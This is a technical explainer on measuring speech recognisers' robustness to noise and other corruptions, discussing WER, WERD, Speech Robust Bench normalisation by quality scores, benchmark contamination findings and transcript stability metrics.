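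Larger recognisers were generally more robust. The multilingual versions of Whisper differ in size but were all trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Averaged over the groups in the table, corruption adds about 26 points to the WER of the smallest (39 million parameters) and 3.5 points to that of the largest (1.55 billion). Shah and colleagues found that the amount of training data mattered less than size, but the recognisers they compared also differed in design.

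Both models were less robust in Spanish than in English. Across the five corruption groups shared by both languages, Whisper large-v2 lost 3.4 points in English and 6.7 in Spanish, while Canary lost 8.0 in English and 12.2 in Spanish.

The first version also compares male and female speakers. Shah and colleagues take the base-2 logarithm of women's WER divided by men's, so a score of 1 means women's WER is twice men's. On clean English, most recognisers did slightly worse for women. Simulated rooms widened the gap and noise narrowed it, but the narrowing may appear only because the score is a ratio. If the WER is 2% for men and 3% for women, women have 50% more errors. If noise then adds ten points to both, the rates are 12% and 13%, so the gap is still one point but women have only 8% more errors.

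Averages can also mislead because WER has no upper limit, and one very high result can outweigh all the others. SpeechT5 has a clean WER of 7.2% on LibriSpeech but scores 528 on dinner parties recorded from across the room, where most other recognisers score between 50 and 100.

### When WER and WERD disagree

Adding clean WER to WERD gives the WER on corrupted speech. For Parakeet and Whisper large-v2 on LibriSpeech, the sums are:

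| Corruption | Parakeet WER | Whisper WER | Parakeet WERD | Whisper WERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental noise | 4.2 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Special effects | 5.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Rooms | 9.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Average of all six groups | 5.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Under environmental noise, under special effects and on average, Parakeet makes fewer errors (lower WER), but Whisper loses less accuracy (lower WERD). Whisper is better on both measures only for rooms. WER is the better basis for choosing a recogniser for noisy recordings like these, and it favours Parakeet, whose users would see fewer errors. WERD is more useful to a developer who wants to know which conditions cause the errors.

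Some of Whisper's errors on clean speech may be only differences in spelling. LibriSpeech's references have *mister* where many people would write *Mr*, and a later version, Whisper large-v3, never writes *mister*. Shah and colleagues remove punctuation and capitals before scoring but don't describe a step that would make *mr* and *mister* match. Without one, each mismatch would count as an error in both clean and noisy speech. WER counts such errors in full, but they largely cancel in WERD because they occur on both sides of the subtraction.

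But subtracting the clean WER also hides the errors a model makes on clean speech. Under environmental noise, MMS-1B is more robust than self-trained wav2vec 2.0 by WERD (5.5 versus 9.2), but its WER is higher (20.9% versus 11.0%). On TED talks, MMS-1B has a WERD of zero for synthetic voices, but its clean WER is already 30.2%, so its transcripts are of little use.

Recordings of accented speech and dinner parties have no clean version to compare against. WERD therefore has to compare different speakers saying different things, and its value depends on which clean recordings the tester chooses. Shah and colleagues' table has no clean WER for these datasets. Plain WER is easier to interpret for real recordings like these.

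### Recognisers and benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

More recent recognisers cope well with moderate noise. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested eleven widely used open recognisers and reported that Gaussian noise at 10 dB, the mildest level in the first version of Speech Robust Bench, had little effect on overall WER. Strong reverberation still raised the WER of some recognisers.

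Other conditions remain hard. *Back to Basics* introduces WildASR, a benchmark in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and tests seven recognisers on it. All the speech comes from real people, since synthetic speech lacks hesitations and unsteady pronunciation and can make recognisers look better than they are. Some of it is conversation and some is people reading aloud. The software then applies these corruptions:

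- Reverberation, in rooms where sound takes 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds to fade by 60 dB.
- Distance, with the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker.
- Telephone compression, using either the G.711 standard of landlines or the GSM standard of older mobile phones.
- Noise gaps, in which three or five bursts of noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, go between stretches of speech.
- Clipping, which flattens the loudest 40% of the waveform, as when someone shouts into a cheap microphone.

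The next table shows the average error rates of the seven recognisers on clean speech and the points that each corruption adds. The Japanese figures are character error rates, which use the same formula as WER but count characters instead of words.

| | English conversation | English reading | Japanese conversation | Japanese reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error rate (%) | 19.9 | 4.1 | 19.7 | 5.1 |
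| Reverberation | +12.0 | +5.3 | +25.5 | +10.4 |
| Distance | +6.1 | +11.7 | +13.9 | +8.4 |
| G.711 telephone | +0.6 | +6.3 | +9.4 | +1.6 |
| GSM telephone | +3.0 | +1.1 | +14.1 | +5.4 |
| Noise gaps | +67.7 | +2.5 | +118.9 | +5.0 |
| Clipping | +10.7 | +11.5 | +32.3 | +8.5 |

Noise gaps increase errors on conversational speech by far the most, even though they don't cover any words. The error rate for Japanese conversation rises to 138.7%, so at least some recognisers must have output a lot of text that nobody said. This figure is an average over seven recognisers, so we can't tell whether they all did this or whether one or two produced very long nonsense. On read speech, the same gaps add only a few percentage points.

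The effect of a corruption therefore depends heavily on the speech it is applied to. In English, the GSM telephone standard is more harmful than G.711 for conversation but less harmful for read speech. A benchmark that uses only audiobooks, as much of Speech Robust Bench does, may rank corruptions differently from one that uses conversation. The ranking of recognisers in WildASR also varied between languages.

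WildASR tests recognisers on corrupted audio and also on speakers and kinds of speech that training data often lacks, such as children, older people, very short replies and sentences cut off in the middle. A recogniser may complete a cut-off sentence with words the speaker never said. If a voice assistant transcribes *delete* as *delete all*, it could delete files the speaker wanted to keep.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which covers speech generation and conversation as well as transcription, likewise found that systems with the best results on clean benchmarks can do much worse on accented, emotional, noisy or casual speech. It recommends reporting a profile of separate scores instead of one total. Canary's results on Speech Robust Bench support this, because its average hides the difference between its scores on noise and on special effects.

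### Familiar corruptions and familiar answers

A recogniser may do well because its training data contained the same corruptions as the test. Shah and colleagues raise this possibility for Whisper. The simulated rooms in the first version of their benchmark come from a 2017 study by Ko and colleagues on adding reverberation to training data, so a recogniser trained with the data from that study has already been trained on the rooms used in the test.

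Whether it matters that a recogniser has trained on the kind of noise used in the test depends on the test's purpose. If a company wants a recogniser for cafés, training on café noise is an advantage, and the low WER is real. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of how the recogniser will handle conditions absent from its training. As with ImageNet-C, a final test on unfamiliar corruptions would help.

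Familiarity with the reference transcripts is more serious because it can lower WER without improving recognition. Lebryk and colleagues looked for this familiarity using VoxPopuli, a popular test set of European Parliament speeches whose references contain many errors. Where the reference is wrong, a correct transcription counts as an error, and a recogniser that reproduces the reference's mistake must be relying on something other than the sound of those words.

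To find the faulty references, they ran four recognisers and flagged every place where all four differed from the reference in the same way. This gave 1,113 suspected errors in 745 recordings, involving about 3% of all reference words. They compared some of these errors with human annotators' corrections, and 93% of those compared were among the corrections. They then counted how often each of the eleven recognisers reproduced the reference's error. They scored each of the four flagging recognisers only on errors that the other three had flagged.

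The six recognisers with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors. The other five, with a WER of 6.5% or more, reproduced at most 10%, and Whisper large-v3 reproduced only 2%. Of the errors that human annotators had found, the first six reproduced 38% to 52% and the other five 7% to 19%.

If 3% of the reference words are wrong, a recogniser that reproduces 30% of those errors has a WER about 0.9 points lower than one that reproduces none. This is most of the gap between the top six and a WER of 6.5%. Lebryk and colleagues note that any recogniser with a WER below 3% on VoxPopuli must be reproducing reference errors.

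Speakers often begin with "thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcripts omit it. Given the whole recording, five of the top six models never transcribed the phrase, and the sixth transcribed it 6% of the time. When Lebryk and colleagues cut the recording down to the phrase itself, the six models transcribed it between 67% and 100% of the time. The models can therefore recognise the words but omit them in recordings that sound like the benchmark.

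In another test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced the numbers in recordings and checked whether the recogniser wrote them anyway. On LibriSpeech, the best-scoring recognisers recovered about 40% of them. Some numbers are easy to guess from the sentence, so this figure alone is weak evidence. For VoxPopuli, they also calculated the recovery rate for only the numbers that were hard for the recognisers to predict without audio. On this subset, the rate for Cohere-Transcribe, one of the top six, rose from 27% to 36%.

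Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a recording also reduced the copying, cutting Cohere-Transcribe's rate of copied errors from 30% to 6%. For some recognisers, removing one pattern from the network's internal activity had a similar effect. Their transcripts became more accurate, with WER against corrected references falling by 25% to 40%, even though WER against the official references rose.

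It is less clear how specific this behaviour is to the benchmark. On new recordings from the European Parliament in June 2026, Cohere-Transcribe's rate fell from 30% to 12%, as expected if it had learned the benchmark in particular. But the rate for Phi-4-Multimodal, another of the six, stayed at 19%, and some recognisers that had rarely copied errors on the benchmark did so more often on the new recordings. Lebryk and colleagues don't know how the behaviour arises in training. Although 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the public training set, the six recognisers copied no more errors for those speakers than for others, so simple leakage of speakers doesn't explain it.

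Corrupting the recordings doesn't reliably prevent copied errors. With Gaussian noise at 10 dB, the rate of copied errors fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen and from 17% to 4% for Parakeet-TDT, but stayed at 29% for Cohere-Transcribe. Lebryk and colleagues therefore warn about benchmarks that add corruptions to public test sets, including Speech Robust Bench.

Cohere-Transcribe copies the same share of errors with and without noise, so its WER is too low in both cases but its WERD is about right. Canary-Qwen loses the benefit of copying when noise is added. By the same rough calculation, its WERD on VoxPopuli would be about 0.6 points too high, making it look less robust than it is. This distortion is small compared with the effect of a severe corruption, but it could decide the ranking at 10 dB, where noise hardly changes the WER of these recognisers.

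The best protection is to test on recordings that developers have never seen. The Open ASR Leaderboard added private test data in May 2026. Corruption tests can also use unseen recordings with little extra work, because the Speech Robust Bench software works on any clean recordings with accurate reference transcripts. A hospital, for example, could record its own staff and apply the published corruptions to the recordings.

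### Errors that matter and errors that don't

WER gives every wrong word the same weight. In the invented example of the heating command, Recogniser P wrote *turn the heating of at nine* on one draw of noise and *turn the heating off at night* on another. Both have a WER of 16.7%. A reader would hardly notice the first error, but the second changes when the heating goes off. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that a missing filler has little effect, while a missing *not* may change the meaning of the sentence.

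Two recognisers can have the same WERD on corrupted speech even if, as noise increases, one drops *the* and *um* and the other gets numbers and names wrong. WERD also doesn't show whether the extra errors at a higher severity are worse than those at lower severities.

Two proposals from October 2026 try to measure directly how serious errors are. *SMART* (2026) has a language model judge whether each stretch of text where the output differs from the reference changes anything important. Its main score, the Semantic Impact Error Rate, counts only the word errors in stretches judged important. It uses the same unit as the ordinary word error rate (WER), so subtracting it from WER shows how much of the total is harmless. If noise raised a recogniser's WER from 5% to 12% but its impact rate only from 2% to 3%, six of the seven extra points would be harmless. To check the model's judgements, five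 people labelled 300 differing stretches from each dataset, of which about 30% were important.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, give the example of *depart at fifteen* transcribed as *depart at fifty*. Only one word is wrong, but the passenger would get the wrong departure time. They sort errors into three tiers:

- Tier 0: the wording changes but the situation stays the same.
- Tier 1: the listener understands something different, but the intended outcome is the same.
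- Tier 2: the outcome itself changes, for example because someone makes a different decision.

The most serious error in a transcript sets its base score, from 0 to 2, with steps of a third for errors on the border between tiers. Further errors can raise the score, but always by less than a third. A hundred harmless errors therefore never count for more than one that changes the outcome, whereas in WER they would count a hundred times as much. However, the score is less sensitive to the number of errors. A transcript with one wrong departure time and no other errors gets nearly the same score as one with several wrong departure times, though the second is clearly worse.

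Using a large language model to judge every error is slow, and its judgments can vary between runs. Lu and colleagues use one only to help prepare training examples for a much smaller model, which scores each transcript in one pass and always gives the same result for the same text. They report that the smaller model's scores improve with more capable recognisers and capture information that other metrics miss. They plan to release the model and data after an internal review.

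How serious an error is also depends on who uses the transcript. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) asks how the same error affects people in medical records, at work and in casual messages, and argues that the users most affected should help decide which failures count. It also calls for separate rates of hallucination and harmful hallucination. A fixed set of tiers can't rate errors correctly for every use, because *fifty* for *fifteen* is dangerous in a note about a dose but only a nuisance in a message about how many chairs to put out.

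## Weighting errors by how hard the corruption is

A single robustness score is an average over dozens of corruptions, and some of them cause far more errors than others. In the English results of Shah and colleagues, Whisper large-v2 has a WERD of 39 points on meetings and dinner parties when the microphone is across the room, and 19 points when the speaker wears it. Its WERD is between 2 and 10 points in the other seven groups of corruptions, which include noise, accents and simulated rooms. The average over all nine groups is 9.3, and the two microphone positions account for 69% of it. Halving the errors from environmental noise would lower this average by about 0.1 points, no more than cutting the errors with the distant microphone by 3% would.

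Speech Robust Bench divides each result by an estimate of the condition's difficulty before averaging, so that the hardest conditions don't dominate the average. If one corruption is four times as hard as another, an error under it counts a quarter as much. All recognisers have the same divisor for a given corruption and severity level, so the division can change their ranking only in the average.

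### Dividing by DeepSpeech's errors

The first version of the benchmark takes its divisor from a baseline recogniser, DeepSpeech, which has the role that AlexNet has in ImageNet-C. For corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the normalised WER is

$$\mathrm{NWER}_{c,s} = \frac{\mathrm{WER}_{c,s}}{\mathrm{WER}_{c,s}^{\text{DeepSpeech}}}$$

A recogniser with an NWER of 0.5 makes half as many errors as DeepSpeech. The tester then averages over all corruptions and severities.

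This differs slightly from ImageNet-C, which adds the errors over all severities before dividing. Suppose DeepSpeech has a WER of 20% at the mildest level and 100% at the strongest, and another recogniser has 10% and 90%. Adding first gives 100/120, or 0.83. Dividing first gives 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. Dividing first gives more weight to the mild level, where the recogniser's lead over DeepSpeech is proportionally larger.

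Shah and colleagues allow any baseline other than the recogniser under test, but advise against one that has unusually high error rates on mild corruptions, or lower error rates on severe corruptions than on mild ones. The choice of baseline matters more for speech than for images because WER has no upper limit. If SpeechT5, which scores 528 on distant recordings of dinner parties, were the baseline for that test, Whisper large-v2's score of 49 would become about 0.1, and one of the hardest tests in the benchmark would barely affect Whisper's average.

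DeepSpeech is also old and inaccurate, with a WER of 17.7% on clean speech in the first version. But a modern baseline has small error rates, and dividing by them would make scores unstable. Parakeet gets about 4% of words wrong under environmental noise, so a one-point change in its WER would change every other model's score by roughly a quarter. Dividing WERD by a baseline's WERD would be worse. MMS-1B has a WERD of zero for synthetic voices on TED talks, so using it as the baseline would make that score undefined.

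### Dividing by lost sound quality

The published version calculates normalised WERD (NWERD) without a baseline recogniser, by dividing WERD by an estimate of how much worse the corrupted audio sounds to a person. The estimate comes from two programs that predict a mean opinion score, the average rating that a panel of listeners would give a recording, usually on a scale from 1 to 5.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) was developed to test telephone networks. It aligns the clean and degraded recordings in time, converts each into a pattern of loudness modelled on human hearing, and turns the differences between the patterns into a predicted rating. DNSMOS is a neural network trained on people's ratings of recordings, and it needs only the degraded recording. The benchmark therefore uses DNSMOS alone for recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, which have no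 clean version.

The predicted ratings are higher for better sound, so the software multiplies them by −1 to get a measure of degradation, $d$. It then rescales each program's results to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25:

$$q = 50 + 25 \times \frac{d - \bar{d}}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean degradation and $\sigma_d$ its standard deviation. Where both programs apply, the final divisor is close to the average of their two scores. These are some of the divisors in a preprint by Shah and colleagues from December 2024:

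| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treble boost | 11.6 | 21.6 | 40.5 | 62.4 |
| Crosstalk (other people talking) | 22.3 | 38.2 | 52.3 | 59.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 52.4 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 100.9 |
| Echo | 54.1 | 53.4 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| Faster tempo | 50.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 69.7 |
| Lower pitch | 60.9 | 67.3 | 53.4 | 83.3 |

The benchmark appears to use these scores as percentages, so that a score of 50 means dividing by 0.5:

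$$\mathrm{NWERD}_{c,s} = \frac{100 \times \mathrm{WERD}_{c,s}}{q_{c,s}}$$

The published figures fit this. For accented Spanish, the quality score is 29.3 and Canary's WERD is 205. Dividing 205 by 0.293 gives 700, the reported NWERD. For accented English, the quality score is 33.1 and Whisper large-v2's WERD is 3.7, and the same calculation gives the reported NWERD of 11.2.

One point of WERD therefore counts as 8.6 points under the mildest treble boost and as 1.0 under the strongest Gaussian noise. Weights this unequal can reverse a ranking. Suppose recogniser A has a WERD of 1 point under the treble boost and 6 under the noise, while recogniser B has 2 and 3. B has the lower average WERD, 2.5 against 3.5, but A has the lower average NWERD, 7.3 against 10.1, because its one-point advantage under the treble boost counts as 8.6 points and its three-point disadvantage under the noise counts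 as only 3.

NWERD also can't be read as a percentage of words. On recorded meetings, Whisper large-v2 has a WERD of 15.9 with the microphone on the speaker and 29.3 with the microphone across the room. The quality scores are 35.8 and 83.9, so the NWERDs are about 44 and 35. Whisper makes many more errors with the distant microphone but has a lower (better) NWERD there. This is the right behaviour if the aim is to penalise errors in easy conditions, but a reader who wants to know where Whisper fails needs the WERD.

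### Flaws in the quality scores

Some scores fall as the corruption gets stronger. As the echo's delay grows from an eighth of a second to a full second, the score drops from 54.1 to 50.6, so an error at the longest delay counts about 7% more than one at the shortest. If longer delays are harder for recognisers, those errors should count less, though the effect on a ranking would be small. The drop is larger for lowered pitch, from 60.9 at a quarter of an octave to 53.4 at three quarters, because the PESQ part of the score falls from 86 to 56 at that one level and then returns to 87.

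For changes of speed and tempo, PESQ gives almost the same score at every level. Speech played 1.25 times as fast at the same pitch scores 79, and speech played at double speed scores 82, close to the highest PESQ score in the table, 86.6. This is probably because PESQ compares the clean and altered recordings moment by moment, and they no longer line up once the tempo differs. DNSMOS doesn't use a clean recording, and its score rises from 24 to 58 as expected. With DNSMOS alone, a point of WERD at the mildest level would count as 4.1, but averaging in PESQ reduces this to 2.0, so a recogniser that has trouble with slightly fast speakers is penalised too little.

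The two programs differ most on synthetic voices, which score 15.7 with DNSMOS and 83.4 with PESQ. A good synthetic voice sounds clean, but PESQ scores it as badly damaged because the voice and timing differ from the original recording. A point of WERD counts as 2.0 with the average of the two programs, but would count as 6.4 with DNSMOS alone and 1.2 with PESQ alone. The choice of program can therefore change the ranking of a recogniser that does unusually well or badly on synthetic speech.

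This also affects comparisons between languages. In the published version, the synthetic Spanish voices have only a DNSMOS score (30.7), while the English ones have a combined score (50.3). The same number of extra errors therefore counts 1.6 times as much in Spanish as in English.

The rescaling causes a deeper problem. The ratio between two scores is meaningful only if zero means no degradation, but zero on this scale is the point two standard deviations below the average degradation. The PESQ part of the score for the mildest treble boost is only 2.4, so on PESQ alone, one point of WERD there would count as 42. A slightly milder corruption could score zero, which would make NWERD undefined, or below zero, in which case extra errors would improve a recogniser's average.

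The mean of 50 is arbitrary as far as listening quality is concerned. Raising it to 100 with the same standard deviation would add 50 points to every score. An error under the mildest treble boost would then count 2.4 times as much as one under the strongest Gaussian noise, instead of 8.7 times. The order of the corruptions by quality would stay the same, but the ranking of recognisers A and B would reverse again.

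The mean and standard deviation also depend on which conditions are in the benchmark, so adding a condition changes every divisor. Most scores in the published table are about a point higher than in the preprint. The score for the mildest treble boost rose from 11.6 to 12.4, which lowers the weight of its errors by 6%. If a tester adds corruptions, the new scores will be comparable with earlier ones only if the tester keeps the old mean and standard deviation.

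The published table also has a score of 82.7 for the strongest Gaussian noise, where the preprint has 100.9. The 82.7 is probably a mistake. If all four divisors for white noise were below 100, every recogniser's NWERD would be higher than its WERD, but Parakeet's NWERD is 1.6 and its WERD is 1.8.

### Sound quality and recognition difficulty

Despite these flaws, a quality score has advantages over DeepSpeech. It doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one ageing recogniser, and it doesn't need replacing when better recognisers appear. It also works in languages DeepSpeech wasn't trained on. An English recogniser's errors on Spanish would be a poor measure of how hard the noise is.

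But a recording can sound bad and be easy to transcribe, or the reverse. Gaussian noise at 20 dB, which has a hundredth of the power of the speech, has a score of 75.6. Crosstalk at 0 dB, where a second voice is as loud as the first, scores only 59.1. The hiss may be more unpleasant to hear, but the second voice is almost certainly harder for a recogniser, because it also consists of words that the recogniser might transcribe. NWERD nonetheless gives errors under the second voice more weight than errors under the hiss.

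The table below compares the two divisors, DeepSpeech's WER on LibriSpeech (clean WER plus WERD) and the average quality score, for each group of corruptions. Both are from the later severity levels. The comparison is rough because the benchmark divides at each severity level separately.

| Group | DeepSpeech WER (%) | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | 61.3 | 59 |
| Audio processing | 53.0 | 54 |
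| Special effects | 47.1 | 52 |
| White noise | 44.0 | 80 |
| Environmental noise | 41.3 | 54 |
| Synthetic voices | 33.1 | 50 |

White noise has by far the highest quality score, but DeepSpeech makes more errors in three of the other groups. An error under white noise counts about 1.4 times as much as an error in a simulated room when the divisor is DeepSpeech's error rate, but about 0.7 times as much when it is the quality score. Switching from DeepSpeech to the quality score therefore favours recognisers whose main weakness is white noise, such as self-trained wav2vec 2.0, over those whose main weakness is rooms or echo, such as Canary.

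The order of difficulty depends on the recogniser. Parakeet, like DeepSpeech, loses more accuracy in rooms than under white noise, while Whisper large-v2 loses about the same in both. Choosing a divisor therefore partly means choosing which weaknesses to penalise.

Researchers who build noise-removal software also measure sound quality and recognition separately. Yoshioka, Gamper and Aichner (2022), presenting the fourth Deep Noise Suppression Challenge, reported that earlier entries had removed noise too aggressively, which distorted the speech and noticeably reduced word accuracy. The speech ratings of those entries had fallen too, but the organisers evidently did not think a quality rating could replace a measure of word accuracy, so they added one. The final score averages word accuracy with ratings of the speech, the background and the overall sound.

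The most direct test would be to run many recognisers on every corruption at every severity and check how well the quality score predicts their average WERD. If it predicts poorly, that average would be a better divisor. Averaging would also reduce the influence of any single recogniser, which was the main problem with DeepSpeech. However, the tester would have to publish the averages and keep them fixed.

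### Why adversarial audio is left out

For adversarial attacks, Shah and colleagues report WERD without weighting it by difficulty. The software computes the attack noise separately for each recogniser, so two recognisers under the same attack receive different audio. Weighting by DNSMOS and PESQ would then mean dividing each recogniser's WERD by a different number.

Suppose an attack adds 50 points to the WER of two recognisers, but the noise needed for the first sounds worse, with a quality score of 80 against 40 for the second (higher scores mean worse sound). The first recogniser's NWERD would be 62.5 and the second's 125. The first would look more robust only because the noise aimed at it was more unpleasant to hear. This weighting may be reasonable, since worse-sounding noise is easier to notice, but how noticeable an attack is and how many words the recogniser gets wrong are separate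 questions.

Attacks also show most clearly that sound quality is a poor guide to difficulty. The preprint lists one quality score for attacks that use the same noise on every recording. That score, 10.3, is the lowest in the table, which means that the noise hardly affects how the speech sounds. Attackers aim to cause many errors with little audible damage. Dividing by 0.103 would multiply those errors by almost ten, and the attacks would dominate any average that included them.

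### Effect on the ranking, and other averages

The division made little difference to the ranking for English. Seven of the recognisers in the main results have complete English data, and ranking them by average WERD gives the same order as ranking them by average NWERD, except for two that are almost tied on both. Whisper large-v2 is first and Canary third on both measures. The differences between recognisers are mostly large and in the same direction on most corruptions, so the weights have little effect on the order.

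The division also did little to stop the hardest conditions from dominating the average. Meetings and dinner parties account for 69% of Whisper large-v2's average WERD and 65% of its average NWERD. Their quality scores, between about 36 and 100, are higher on average than those of the other groups, but their errors are higher by a much wider margin.

Dividing by the quality score made the problem worse in Spanish. The accented Spanish recordings sound clean, so their score is low, and dividing by it more than triples an error rate that was already very high. Accented speech accounts for 77% of Canary's average WERD over six groups of corruptions. In the published results, which include a seventh group, it accounts for 83% of the average NWERD and puts Canary last of six recognisers, when it would otherwise be second.

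A geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ results together and takes the $n$th root, would avoid much of this. With $W_i$ for a recogniser's WER on condition $i$ and $b_i$ for the divisor,

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{W_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} W_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} b_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every recogniser, so changing the divisors rescales all the scores by the same factor. The ranking is therefore the same whether the tester bases the divisors on DeepSpeech or DNSMOS, or uses no divisors. The score responds to proportional changes in WER, so halving the WER under a mild treble boost improves the score as much as halving it on speech recorded at a dinner party.

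The geometric mean works better with WER than with WERD, because a single WERD of zero would make the product zero, and WERD can be negative if a recogniser does better on the altered audio. It also gives less weight to very large errors than the arithmetic mean does. Across the six Spanish groups in the preprint, where all the WERDs are positive, it moves Canary from sixth of seven recognisers to fourth. That is a fairer summary of Canary's overall results, but a poor guide for a company whose callers have a variety of Spanish accents, which needs to see the 205 on its own.

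## Comparing a recogniser's transcripts with one another

One way to measure a recogniser's stability is to calculate the variance of its word error rate (WER) over repeated draws of the same kind of noise, as the first version of Speech Robust Bench does. In the heating command example, this variance is zero for both P and Q, because each of their transcripts has exactly one error. A tester has to compare the transcripts themselves to see that P's error changes between draws while Q's is always *eating*.

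### How often transcripts change, and by how much

The simplest metric is the transcript change rate, the share of pairs of transcripts that differ at all. Suppose a tester disturbs each of $K$ recordings $m$ times, and let $h_{k,i}$ be the output for recording $k$ under draw $i$. Then

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} [\,h_{k,i} \neq h_{k,j}\,]$$

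where $\binom{m}{2} = m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs and the bracket is 1 if the two transcripts differ. This is the nearest relative of ImageNet-P's flip probability, with a whole transcript in place of a label.

Pairwise disagreement also measures the size of the change. It replaces the bracket with the edit distance between the two transcripts, divided by a length $L_k$:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \frac{\mathrm{ED}(h_{k,i}, h_{k,j})}{L_k}$$

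For the heating command, with $L_k$ set to the six words of the reference, the results are:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits between draws 1 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits between draws 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Edits between draws 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of pairs that differ | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Mean pairwise disagreement | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Largest pairwise disagreement | 33.3% | 0% | 50% |

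P and R have the same mean disagreement because they get the same number of words wrong, each on exactly one draw. The mean is the same whether those errors fall in three different transcripts or all in one. The change rate differs between P and R, and so does the largest disagreement, which is higher for R because its errors are all in one transcript.

*X-AuT* (2026), which describes a way of compressing speech models, uses the largest disagreement to filter training data. For each recording, it compares three texts: the transcript supplied with the data and the outputs of two recognisers. The largest of the three pairwise edit rates helps place the recording in one of nine tiers, from full agreement downwards. A maximum suits this purpose because one bad text is enough to make a training example doubtful.

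The change rate depends heavily on sentence length. If noise changes each word with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, it changes 11% of six-word commands and 45% of thirty-word sentences. Change rates for voice commands and audiobooks are therefore not comparable, whereas pairwise disagreement adjusts for length.

Some testers may prefer to count the recordings whose transcript changes on at least one draw, but that count rises with the number of draws. If each draw has a 10% chance of changing the transcript, about 27% of recordings will have changed after three draws and 96% after thirty. With the share of differing pairs, extra draws only make the estimate more precise.

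### Comparing with the clean transcript

Instead of comparing noisy transcripts with one another, a tester can compare each one with the transcript of the undisturbed recording, as ImageNet-P does for noise. With $h_{k,0}$ for the clean output, the average distance is

$$\frac{1}{Km} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\mathrm{ED}(h_{k,i}, h_{k,0})}{L_k}$$

Suppose P, Q and R all transcribe the clean heating command correctly. Their clean transcripts then match the reference, so this distance equals the WER, which is 16.7% for all three. The share of noisy transcripts that differ from the clean one is 100% for P and Q and 33.3% for R. Q is therefore tied with P as the least stable recogniser, although it is the most stable when the tester compares noisy transcripts with one another. But if Q also writes *eating* on clean speech, its share drops to zero.

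These results are compatible. Comparing a noisy transcript with the clean one measures the effect of adding noise, while comparing noisy transcripts with one another measures how much the output depends on the particular noise. The second comparison is more relevant for a recogniser that will always work in a noisy car, because its users will never see the clean transcript.

A clean transcript can also serve as the reference when no human transcript exists. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of using recognisers to judge noise-removal software, mentions this option. *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) instead uses a different recogniser's transcript. It ranks 41 models by average performance and scores each one against the best of the others. This tests accuracy more than stability. If Q's own clean transcript contains *eating*, comparing against it misses the error, but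 a better recogniser would probably have written *heating*.

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a speech recogniser can give different outputs for the same input. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that two runs of Whisper with the same parameters generally give slightly different transcripts and different hallucinations. When a recogniser varies in this way, a tester should transcribe the same file several times and report how much the transcripts disagree, alongside the disagreement under noise. If disagreement is 3% for identical audio and 8% for noisy audio, noise accounts for only about five percentage points.

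Even that control may not be enough for claims about a particular kind of disturbance. *Compared to What?* (2026) altered medical prompts for language models, for example by making the wording more uncertain or changing the patient's gender. In 14 of 24 combinations of alteration, task and model, the answers changed more than they did when the same prompt was rerun. But in 12 of those 14, the effect of a harmless paraphrase of similar size was enough to explain the change. Likewise, a tester who claims that café noise in particular makes a recogniser unstable needs to show that other noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) has less effect.

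### What to divide by

All the transcripts of the heating command have six words, so the choice of length makes no difference there. It makes a large difference when the lengths vary. If a recogniser writes *yes* on one draw and *yes it is* on another, the edit distance is two, and the disagreement could be any of these:

| Divisor | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Reference (*yes*, one word) | 200% |
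| Average of the two outputs (two words) | 100% |
| Longer output (three words) | 66.7% |
| Both outputs together (four words) | 50% |

Dividing by the length of the reference puts disagreement on the same scale as WER and gives every recogniser the same divisor. But the tester needs a reference, or at least its word count. The result also has no upper limit, like WER. *Too Good to Be True* found that Whisper sometimes repeats itself in a loop, with a word accuracy as low as −2061%, or more than 21 errors for every word in the reference.

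Dividing by the length of the longer output requires no reference and limits disagreement to 100%, but a recogniser can lower its disagreement by padding its transcripts. If P added the same six invented words to the end of every transcript, its disagreement would fall from 33.3% to 16.7%, though its outputs would vary just as much.

*English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) divides the number of edits between two texts by their combined length. It compares each reference with a recogniser's output to find recordings that don't match their text, and removes about 4,000 with a score above 0.3. For texts of equal length, a score of 0.3 means that the number of edits is 60% of the length of each, so the threshold is more lenient than a WER of 30%.

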